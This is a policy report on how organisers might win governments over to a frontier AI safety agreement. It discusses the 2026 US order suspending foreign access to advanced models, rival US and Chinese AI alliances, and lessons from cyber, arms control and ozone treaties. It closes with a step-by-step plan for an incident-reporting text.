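Access to the most advanced models is easy to limit to members, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could withhold this access from everyone abroad. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company switched off both models for all its customers to ensure compliance, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After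 Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and foreign customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. According to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*, selected American organisations got it back first, and Anthropic planned to work with American officials to extend access to more partners at home and overseas through Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme for vetted organisations.

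The G7 leaders met in Évian while the models were still unavailable. President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He pleaded with the United States to share its most advanced AI and asked that the countries' security agencies cooperate first. He warned that American companies could lose value if they cut customers off like a light switch, and said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

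The order gave France reasons both to cooperate and to build AI at home. It added to an existing worry, since distrust of American technology companies was already growing and the European Commission had published plans to strengthen European AI earlier that month. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) had warned that technology controls make countries less willing to take part in AI governance, though their programme is Chinese-led and has an obvious interest in criticising export controls. France, however, became keener on talks, partly because it wanted something from the country that had cut it off.

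The June order makes access a stronger offer for an organiser to make, but a harder one to keep. If Anthropic had promised Marenia access on 11 June, the American government's order would have forced it to break that promise the next day. A credible guarantee therefore needs the American government's agreement, perhaps to a notice period or an exemption for members' hospitals and security agencies. Without that agreement, Marenia can use suppliers from several countries, or models that it downloads and runs on its own computers. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model, but it also cannot be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous.

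Access also creates safety risks, because every extra ministry that can use a model with strong hacking skills is another place where somebody could misuse it or steal a password. The group should offer only models that have passed its tests, and limit the most dangerous functions to vetted defenders.

### Could middle powers build advanced AI together?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that middle powers build advanced AI together by pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent. Yoshua Bengio wrote it with researchers from institutions in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). They argue that countries without their own advanced models, or the hardware to train them, will have to choose between dependence and weakness.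 The note came out in November 2025, seven months before the American order supported its argument.

Some governments have taken small steps in this direction. According to the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, the two countries agreed in February to explore wider access to computing power and joint work on frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle". Norway would also look into joining the Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which trusted partners try to reduce their strategic dependence on outside technology. Agreeing to explore these steps commits neither country to a budget. Both later signed the September Call and the Paris Call, so a government can want both its own AI and common safety rules.

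A shared model would be a powerful members-only benefit because no foreign government could withdraw it, but it would be expensive. Okolo and Raji cite a 2024 estimate that training a leading model would cost a billion dollars by 2027, or $50 million each if 20 countries split it. Many finance ministries could find that much, but it would pay for only one training run. The group would also need data centres, staff and, soon afterwards, a successor model.

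Safety researchers have reason to be divided about a frontier AI laboratory owned jointly by governments. It could add to the competitive pressure that makes companies cut corners, but the governments could also let outside researchers examine everything in it, which private companies rarely allow. A shared computing centre for testing models would be a cheaper first step. It would be useful within a year or two even if the members never agreed to train a model, and they would learn whether they can run a project together.

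### What does a developer's gift buy?

Frontier developers can offer several of these things without waiting for a government. They can warn countries about problems with their own models, lend engineers, train officials, open their systems to evaluators and donate computing time. For an organiser who already has the developers' support, this is the quickest help to arrange.

This kind of offer is also the most likely to buy influence. Suppose a developer gives Marenia's digital ministry two years of free access to its best model and trains thirty officials to use it. By the third year, the ministry's work depends on the model, and the thirty officials know that company's tools better than any rival's. When the regulator considers fining the company for hiding an incident, the digital minister will call to question whether the fine is necessary, without the company having to ask.

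Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu already set standards in practice that poorer countries have to follow, because the companies control the infrastructure and much of the research. The concern that gifts to a ministry could change its decisions rests on general reasoning about dependence, since their chapter doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible enough to justify some precautions.

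The simplest arrangement is for several developers to contribute to a common pool run by the participating governments or a neutral institute. Marenia would then receive training from the pool and wouldn't owe any one company a favour. The terms should be public and last for a fixed period. No company should make its help depend on how Marenia votes on a text or whether it signs. A developer that wants good safety rules should be able to accept these conditions.

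### The American offer

An organiser's offers have to compete with those of the two AI superpowers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to computer chips. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group included 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, after its June summit. Its founder, the American official Jacob Helberg, also wants it to shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

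On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow the next week, but their signatures remain unconfirmed.

The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full, defines two things that the members want to protect. One is sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The other is the critical infrastructure behind AI, such as ports, energy and communications networks. The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and plan working groups, with five proposed so far:

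- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- supply chains
- secure hubs for those supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI itself

The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" where most governments would use "artificial intelligence", and a footnote explains that some participants use the two terms to mean the same thing. A footnote like this is an easy way to get past a disagreement over a word.

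Pax Silica addresses two of the five reasons countries hesitate. It offers a country that fears losing investment a place among trusted suppliers, and it lets a country that depends on the United States show loyalty. Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, described the aim as "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that countries keep their technological independence through close alliances, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

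But the declaration does not guarantee its members access to American models. The June order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of founding members such as Japan and South Korea. The European Union joined on 23 June, while the models were still unavailable to its citizens. Its member states had given preliminary consent before the order, so the order neither prompted the EU to join nor stopped it. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026) calls the result an advanced form of vassalage, which is too strong for a non-binding declaration. But a government that joins to gain access should ask for a written promise of it.

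The declaration doesn't require anyone to test a model for loss of control, but seven of its ten signatories, including the United States, India and Japan, were not on the September Call's launch list. An organiser who wants to discuss incident reporting with those governments could ask a friendly member, such as Singapore, to raise it in the working group on security and resilience. China won't be there, and its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA.

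### The Chinese offer

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and held the signing ceremony in Shanghai a year later. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding treaty. Representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members in November.

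China was the first to ratify the treaty, early that month. Vesti.ru reported that Russia's government accepted it on 18 November. Klerk.ru, another Russian site, says the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational in November.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), and it plans joint research and education projects. This addresses the second reason for hesitating, limited capacity, more directly than either leaders' declaration does. The treaty describes the organisation as independent and as following the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs'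 *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). But China proposed it, hosts it and keeps the treaty documents, so members should expect China to have a lot of influence over it.

Nearly twice as many countries signed this treaty as signed the September Call at its launch, even though a treaty is a more formal commitment. One likely reason is that the organisation promises its members something they can use. China also had a year to recruit, while Norway and Finland seem to have had days or weeks, and many governments have their own reasons to please Beijing. A treaty that sets up an organisation also doesn't have to restrain any country's AI companies.

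Brazil is the most interesting founding member for an organiser because it wasn't listed on either leaders' declaration but was willing to join a new AI body whose stated purpose included access to the technology. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Brazilian minister Esther Dweck was among the founders' representatives in Shanghai.

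An organiser should write the safety text so that Marenia can sign it without choosing between the American and Chinese offers. Members of either country's group, or of both, should be able to sign, so the text should leave out export controls, praise for either group and any sentence about which countries count as trusted.

### What do Global Majority countries ask for?

Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They give several reasons why these countries are often missing from AI governance. Many have few specialists, and the ones they train often move abroad. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, so ministries there have more basic work to do than AI governance. Western governments and institutions also dominate the forums where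 most of the important discussions take place. Other countries are often invited to the sidelines, or asked to sign a text that others have already drafted.

The chapter's main recommendation is to give Global Majority countries a role at the beginning, with rotating leadership and regional working groups that can make decisions. It also recommends money for travel and local research, fellowships for policymakers, shared materials in several languages, and regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. It says Global Majority governments should pay for some of this themselves. The chapter reviews laws, strategies and earlier research but didn't survey governments, so an organiser should still ask each ministry what it needs.

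Regional leadership seems to bring countries in. In April 2025, a summit in Rwanda produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. Only two African countries, Kenya and South Africa, signed the September Call at its launch. The Rwandan summit had other advantages, since it was about jobs and development and the declaration came with a proposed $60 billion AI fund. A text on frontier testing would have won less support in Kigali, but probably more than the same text would have won coming from Europe.

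A seat in the drafting isn't enough by itself to get a country to sign. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but ten months after it opened for signature, none had signed. They may have disliked the result, or their parliaments may have been slow. The convention was also produced by a European organisation in which the five had no vote. An organiser who gives Marenia a seat should therefore ask early which changes it would need in order to sign, and make sure its ministries can get help once the text is written.

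Some groups already help officials. AI Safety Asia, for example, trains civil servants in Asian countries, and the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa does policy research across the continent. An organiser can send money or engineers to such groups instead of opening its own academy.

### Joining on conditions, or joining in part

A treaty can use a minimum participation clause to address the concern of an economy minister who expects a data centre to move to a neighbouring country, which money and training don't solve. Under such a clause, the treaty's duties begin only when enough countries have joined.

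The Cape Town Agreement on the safety of fishing vessels could enter into force only after at least 22 states with a combined 3,600 qualifying vessels had joined. Argentina became the 28th state on 24 February 2026 and brought the total to 3,754 vessels, according to Marine Technology News' *Argentina Accedes Cape Town Agreement, Entry into Force February 2027* (2026). The agreement already had enough states without Argentina, so the vessel requirement had been delaying it. That requirement protected fishing countries from taking on costs while the largest fleets stayed out.

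It also took a long time. Governments adopted the agreement in 2012, and it will enter into force in February 2027. Two earlier attempts, from 1977 and 1993, never entered into force. A 15-year wait would be too long to be useful for frontier AI, so an organiser should keep the threshold low enough to reach and let willing countries apply the text provisionally in the meantime.

An AI treaty could take effect once enough countries have ratified it and their combined AI industries are large enough, measured by something like computing power. But a condition that only the United States or China can satisfy lets that country block the treaty from taking effect. For Marenia, it may be enough that its competitors join. Testing could become mandatory once ten countries have ratified, including two of the three neighbours competing with Marenia for a data centre. Marenia's minister could then vote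 for the treaty without fearing that her country would be the only one with the rule, though this condition would do little to stop free-riding.

The other device is tiered commitments, which let countries accept different levels of duty within one arrangement, so a government that isn't ready for the fullest commitments can still take part. Pax Silica works roughly like this, whether or not its founders planned it. In June, 35 signatories accepted a light statement on AI opportunities, promising to promote innovation-friendly regulation and involve the private sector, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The group had 26 members by Bean's count. Ten of them then signed the San Francisco Declaration, which includes definitions and working groups.

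A safety agreement could use three tiers:

1. Countries in the first tier endorse the aims, attend meetings and get training.
2. Those in the second also report serious incidents, and receive the technical details of other members' incidents.
3. Those in the third make independent testing compulsory, and get access to tested models and a share of the group's computing power.

Benefits should increase with each tier's duties, or countries will have no reason to move up. Training should be offered in the first tier because a country that lacks engineers needs it to reach the third. Marenia might spend three years in the first tier, send a dozen people to a partner institute, and then be able to run the tests the third tier requires.

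Tiers could also become permanent, with rich countries making the decisions and the others only endorsing them. Countries in every tier should therefore help write the common rules, and the agreement should state in advance what a country must do to move up. Otherwise, members that would rather not share their computing power may decide whether Marenia moves up.

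## How did campaigns in other fields win governments over, and in what order?

A good offer can still fail if the wrong government makes it or if it comes too early. Organisers in cybersecurity, arms control and environmental protection have already had to work out who should make an offer and in what order to approach governments. Most of their texts began to attract states only after one government had adopted them as its own.

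### Cybersecurity, where the companies moved first

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked governments for a treaty to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposed that governments stop attacking private companies and critical infrastructure, stop stealing intellectual property, and tell software makers about security flaws instead of stockpiling them. An independent organisation, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish the evidence against the country responsible. Technology companies would defend customers everywhere and refuse to help anyone carry out attacks, acting as a "neutral Digital Switzerland".

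Two very destructive attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, followed within five months, but these crises were not enough to win governments over. Even after NotPetya, which cost roughly ten billion dollars worldwide, no state was willing to say that the attack broke international law, according to Broeders and van den Berg (2020) in *Governing Cyberspace*.

Smith was asking governments to give up offensive cyber capabilities they were still developing. Diplomats doubted that states would limit their own options in this way, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) reported, and sceptics suspected Microsoft of presenting its own interests as everyone's. A research centre linked to NATO also rejected the idea, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NATO cyber group rejects Microsoft's call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*. By November 2018 Smith was calling the convention a "long-term aspiration".

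Companies were easier to recruit. In April 2018, 34 firms signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which had 110 members by July 2019. Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez examined its four promises in a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's book. Two of them, on sharing information and building skills, covered things that security companies already did or sold. In another, the firms promised not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", which left out attacks on other governments. Gorwa and Peez argue that many smaller firms joined to be associated with Microsoft, which had a reputation to repair after the 2013 Snowden disclosures revealed its work with American intelligence. A foreign ministry will probably ask an organiser who has recruited ten AI developers what each one gave up by signing.

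France then took over, and on 12 November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which his government had planned closely with Microsoft. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* lists 51 governments among the first 370 signatories, including every EU member and 27 of NATO's 29 members. The Call came 21 months after the speech by Microsoft's president and kept little of what he had proposed.

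| Date | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 (launch) | 51 | 130 to 150 |
| November 2019 | 74 | More than 600 |
| February 2021 | 79 | 688 |
| April 2025 | 81 | 706 |

The number of companies at launch is given as a range because the official accounts differ. The World Economic Forum (2018) gave 150 companies, and the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on Cyberspace* gave 130 "corporations and groups". The later figures come from Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019), the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, and the Paris Call's own page, *For trust and security in cyberspace*.

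Twenty-three states joined in the first year and only seven in the next five and a half. ABC Color reported that France's 2026 call on AI is also open to new signatories. If it follows the same pattern, most new signatories will join before November 2027.

The most valuable signature, that of the United States, came late. The Trump administration had declined to join in 2018, according to Axios' *U.S. joins global cybersecurity partnership ignored by Trump* (2021). Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support on 10 November 2021, and the European Union joined at the same time. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives on Space and Cybersecurity* (2021) calls the text a "voluntary commitment" and says that the United States reads it as consistent with its existing obligations. Washington could therefore join without changing any policy, and the difference from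 2018 was a new president. China, Russia and India never signed, although the Chinese company Huawei did in 2019.

It is hard to show that the Paris Call changed how any state behaves. It imposes no binding duties, and the investigating body that Smith wanted disappeared. The German Marshall Fund, in a brief produced jointly with Microsoft, found no mechanism for pressing signatories to follow the nine principles and no tool for tracking whether they did. France set up working groups in March 2021, more than two years after the launch. The Tech Accord's companies chaired one on opening UN negotiations to outsiders and published its report that November, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call*. In mid-2022, the Paris Peace Forum was still asking how to "achieve actual implementation" in *Paris Call Meeting at the International Cybersecurity Forum*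 (2022).

The call probably had more influence as a meeting place. In October 2020 France and its partners proposed a permanent UN programme on state behaviour in cyberspace, backed by about 40 countries. The United States and Russia each proposed a different plan, but the idea survived in some form when UN members agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent forum.

France had two advantages in 2018 that an AI organiser may lack. Dozens of leaders were in Paris that week for the centenary of the 1918 armistice. The text also built on norms that government experts had already agreed at the UN, so most foreign ministries had approved similar language before. Fewer such norms exist for AI.

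The interests also differ, because the cybersecurity companies were asking governments to restrain themselves, whereas a frontier AI text mainly restrains the companies. That should make the text easier for a government to sign, but it also makes a draft from the companies more suspect. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, by Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), still recommends cyber diplomacy as a model for AI, though it lists slow UN talks, overlapping frameworks and weak enforcement among that model's problems. Microsoft and two security firms helped fund the report, which may partly explain why it favors the model.

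### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies promised to keep terrorist and violent extremist content off the internet. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight technology companies supported it at the launch. Ardern added 31 more countries at the UN General Assembly that September.

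The United States declined to join the Christchurch Call in 2019, citing freedom of speech. It joined in May 2021, half a year before it joined the Paris Call. Both initiatives had started without needing American approval and were still open to new supporters when a friendlier administration took office.

The Christchurch Call also led the large platforms to turn their joint counter-terrorism forum into an independent organisation with its own staff, and to agree on procedures for the hours after an attack. When a gunman in Buffalo streamed his attack in 2022, the platform Twitch cut the stream within two minutes, though copies still spread on other sites.

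Ardern could make a narrow request of companies that already had the tools to remove videos, after a crime that millions of people had seen. Warnings about losing control of AI are mostly forecasts, and even the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed few people directly. An AI organiser can copy Ardern's narrow request and her second round of signatures in September, but can't reproduce the public pressure.

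### Three weapons bans that began with charities

The campaigns to ban landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all started outside government, and each needed states to turn its demand into a treaty.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead state | Canada | Norway | Norway at first, then mainly Austria and Mexico |
| Core group | About a dozen, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa | Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa |
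| First conference to signature | October 1996 to December 1997 | February 2007 to December 2008 | March 2013 to September 2017 |
| States that signed at the opening | 122 | 94 | About 50 |
| Main absentees | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO |
| Effect on weapons | Most members have no stockpile left | Members have destroyed their declared stockpiles | No warhead dismantled |

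**Landmines.** The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992. Governments first took the problem to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members tightened the rules in May 1996 but could not reach consensus on a ban. That October, Canada invited the states that wanted a ban to Ottawa. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, told them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty, though negotiations on it had not yet begun. He had not warned most of the delegations, and several were furious.

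With a date now set, Austria wrote a draft, the core group took it through meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and African governments discussed it at a conference in South Africa. In Brussels, 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a ban, and signing it became the condition for joining the final negotiation in Oslo. Decisions there needed only a two-thirds majority, so no single country could block the text. The United States came to Oslo asking for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused.

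Today 162 countries are bound by the treaty, and 94 have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, so it has a stake in the treaty's reputation. The stigma against mines has also spread to countries outside the treaty, but less reliably, since 15 of them still make mines or keep the option to.

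The landmine treaty has had its first withdrawals. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, citing the "security situation in our region". The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia, although the treaty doesn't allow this, and has since made and used new mines. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined over roughly the same period.

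All five countries that left had ratified late, in 2003 or afterwards, and all are near Russia, which never joined. Three of them also signed the September Call. The withdrawals show that a government can abandon even a ratified promise when it feels threatened by a country that never made it, but they don't make these countries unreliable partners on AI.

AI diplomats can learn more from the landmine campaign about how to negotiate an agreement than about what it should contain. Mines were cheap and had limited military value, their victims could speak at conferences, and officials could count and destroy stockpiles. Frontier models, by contrast, are commercially valuable, most of the feared harm lies in the future, and anyone who has a copy can make another.

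**Cluster munitions.** A cluster munition scatters many small bomblets, some of which don't explode until a civilian finds them. In November 2006, the members of the same consensus-based convention could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway immediately announced its own process. In February 2007, forty-six states agreed in Oslo to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. The core group then held conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and a separate one for African states in Livingstone, Zambia, before the final negotiation in Dublin.

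American allies were the hardest to win over. They feared that their soldiers could face prosecution for fighting alongside American forces that still used cluster munitions. The negotiators in Dublin added an article that allows joint operations with countries outside the treaty. Campaigners disliked it, but it met the allies' main objection without letting them keep the weapons. In the last days of the conference, Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, overrode his armed forces' reluctance and gave up the British stockpile. An organiser may therefore need a head of government's help at the end of negotiations, as well as at the beginning, if a ministry resists.

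In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The comparison with AI fails in much the same ways as the landmine comparison. Another difference is that cluster munition campaigners could ask governments for a complete ban because hardly anyone outside the armed forces would miss the weapon, whereas Marenia's hospitals and banks would miss AI.

**Nuclear weapons.** Norway opened this process too, with a conference in March 2013 on what nuclear explosions do to people. After a new government took office that October, Norway lost interest in a ban and later stayed away from the negotiations. The campaign survived because other states were already involved. Mexico and Austria held the next two conferences, and the core group took the proposal to the UN General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 to start negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states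 voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it.

Fewer than half of the states that had voted for the treaty signed it when it opened in September. Over 70 have since joined in full, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. But the nuclear-armed countries have kept their warheads. AI organisers are a little better placed, because a frontier developer can sign a commitment even if its government won't, while no missile manufacturer could give up a country's arsenal.

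These three campaigns are famous because they ended in treaties, so they make the method look more reliable than it is. The campaign against autonomous weapons has had support from similar charities, Nobel laureates and a large majority of states for 13 years, but it has not won a treaty. No government has yet left the consensus forum and set a date for a treaty, as Canada and Norway did. This failure is consistent with that step being decisive, but one case can't prove it.

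### How the ozone treaty brought in reluctant states

The Montreal Protocol is the other important case in which industry changed sides early. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and by the 1980s scientists had strong evidence that these chemicals damaged the ozone layer. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1986 American producers, including DuPont, the largest, accepted the idea of international limits. They expected tighter rules at home and wanted their European and Japanese competitors to face the same ones. Frontier developers may have a similar motive, and an organiser can appeal to it openly as self-interest.

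Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop selling CFCs to those countries and buying products containing CFCs from them. Staying out could therefore mean losing customers for a country such as South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods and joined in 1992.

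Trade limits were less effective at winning over governments that could not afford to switch. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out because they expected to pay more for refrigeration to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the recipients help decide how to spend the money.

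Every UN member has since joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. The order was important because industry's change of mind made a treaty possible, trade limits gave outsiders a reason to join, and the fund then removed the largest holdouts' remaining objection.

Three differences make this hard to copy for AI. The American government led the ozone talks, so members had large markets from the beginning, but few developers would worry about a ban on imports into the six countries known to have signed in Paris. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator, but customers can use a foreign model over the internet without it passing through customs. And DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing to sell in its place. The closest equivalent would be for members to buy AI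 for hospitals and ministries only from developers that accept independent tests. The fund is easier to copy, since an AI version could pay for evaluators in countries that have none.

### Fourteen months to a signature

Suppose a charity in Geneva has written support from ten developers and many leading scientists, but not from any government. It starts work in January 2027 and wants governments to sign a non-binding text in March 2028. Canada also took 14 months to get a treaty, but that effort had a government leading it from the start. The months below are estimates, and steps 4 to 6 overlap.

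| Step | Months | Official to approach | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix one request | 1–2 | A foreign ministry's legal adviser, informally | Officials can't tell which ministry would carry it out |
| 2. Find a lead state | 2–5 | The prime minister's diplomatic adviser; the foreign ministry's technology ambassador | Warm words, but no named official and no date |
| 3. Form a core group | 5–7 | Heads of multilateral affairs in six to eight foreign ministries | All the members are European, or they only want to be "kept informed" |
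| 4. Brief capitals and missions | 7–10 | The desk officer in the capital; the diplomat who covers AI in Geneva or New York | Missions have no instructions after a second briefing |
| 5. Circulate a draft | 9–12 | Foreign ministries' legal advisers | Only friends comment, or each round cuts into the request |
| 6. Settle the companies' role | 10–12 | Economy ministries, with each developer's chief lawyer | A company wants to approve the wording |
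| 7. Open the text for signature | 15 | Heads of government's offices | Fewer than 20 written confirmations a month before |
| 8. Publish one verified list | 15 | The lead state's treaty office | Two governments publish different lists |
| 9. Fund follow-up | 12–39 | Budget officials in foreign and finance ministries | No paid staff and no next meeting on signing day |

The charity chooses incident reporting as its request: "Participants intend to tell one another of a serious frontier AI incident within three days, and to name an office that answers at any hour." Its scientists want to add a limit on model capabilities, and two of the developers want protection from lawsuits. The charity should refuse both. Smith asked states for half a dozen different things and a new organisation, so every ministry could find something to dislike, while the landmine campaign asked for a ban without exceptions.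 The legal adviser will also want to know whether existing arrangements cover the problem. Rice and Lindsey Curtet suggest checking this first for cyber risks, and the charity should have a half-page answer ready.

Austria, Ireland and Mexico were in the core groups for all three weapons bans, and they also backed the recent proposal on autonomous weapons. Their foreign ministries know how to run this kind of process, so the charity should call them early about acting as lead state, alongside Norway and Finland. A lead state has to meet the same tests as a good host, and it also has to ask friendly governments to sign.

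Ireland looks especially promising because it signed the September Call and chaired the final negotiation on cluster munitions. But it depends heavily on tax from American technology companies, so its finance ministry could object. Support from ten developers might help answer that objection if some of them employ people in Dublin. If Ireland has not named an official and a date by the end of May, the charity should thank it and turn to the next country. If no country has agreed by the summer, the request is probably too large and should go back to the first step, because launching with companies alone would produce another agreement without governments, like the Tech Accord.

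**The core group.** If Ireland agrees, it might invite Mexico, South Africa, Singapore, Kenya, Norway and Marenia, whose digital minister is keen but could not have got a whole initiative through her cabinet. Each country should take on a job, such as hosting a regional meeting or calling its neighbours. An election in Ireland could end its leadership, as Norway's did in the nuclear campaign in 2013, so at least one other member should have the contacts, drafts and authority to continue without it.

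A diplomat in Geneva or New York can't commit her country without instructions from the capital, and the desk officer who writes those instructions often doesn't know what other delegations think. The charity should give both the same two-page briefing within the same fortnight. The landmine campaign had national branches that could visit ministries, and an AI charity can use scientists instead, starting with the International AI Safety Report's national advisers. Month nine is September 2027, when foreign ministers will be in New York for the General Assembly and Ireland can gather 30 of them.

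Ireland sends out the draft from its own foreign ministry, without the charity's logo. It allows two rounds of comments with firm deadlines and announces at the start that it will settle the wording after consultation, so that a country can stay out but cannot hold up the others. The drafters should decide privately which words they will not give up (here, probably "within three days") and be flexible about the rest. Marenia's interior ministry still wants an exemption for police systems. A sentence allowing governments to leave out operational details would be the equivalent here of the joint-operations article from Dublin.

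The ten developers have no vote on the government text, so they put their commitments on a separate page. Each promises to report serious incidents to its home government within one day and names the employee responsible for doing so. Asking for a name helps test sincerity, because a company that only wants to appear on a list will be slow to give one. The charity should settle these commitments before the launch, since a government that discovers a company's last-minute edits may withdraw.

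By early February 2028, Ireland should have written confirmations from at least 20 governments in several regions that they will sign. If only 12 have confirmed, it would do better to postpone the signing ceremony and quietly start the reporting network among those 12, because journalists will compare the number of signatories with the September Call's. The text stays open for signature after the ceremony. The core group should plan a second signing at the General Assembly in September 2028, as Ardern did in 2019, while attention is still high and before new signatures slow down.

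One official in Dublin keeps the list and dates every version. The other participants link to this page instead of publishing their own copies, which avoids the confusion that followed the 2026 Paris Call.

When the landmine treaty opened for signature, Canada announced C$100 million to clear mines and help victims. The campaign has published an annual report on compliance ever since, now in its 28th edition. The 2018 Paris Call, by contrast, had no working groups for more than two years. The incident network needs much less money than mine clearance, perhaps a million dollars a year for four staff, secure communications and travel. Governments should pay at least half, so that the network doesn't depend on donors with investments in AI. In June 2028 the staff should send every participant a fictional incident on a Sunday night and publish how many offices answered within three days.

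## Is an agreement worth having without the United States and China?

Suppose the charity's plan works and 20 governments sign its text on incident reporting in March 2028, but the United States and China do not. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so the signatories would learn of many serious incidents only if a company told them or the damage reached their own networks. Whether the text was worth the effort depends on how much the signatories can do alone and whether either country is likely to join later.

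### What the American government rejects and what it accepts

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still endorsed the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary work and gave no international body any authority. The Trump administration therefore seems to object mainly to institutions with power over American companies, though that can't be its only objection, because it also voted against informal UN discussions of military AI.

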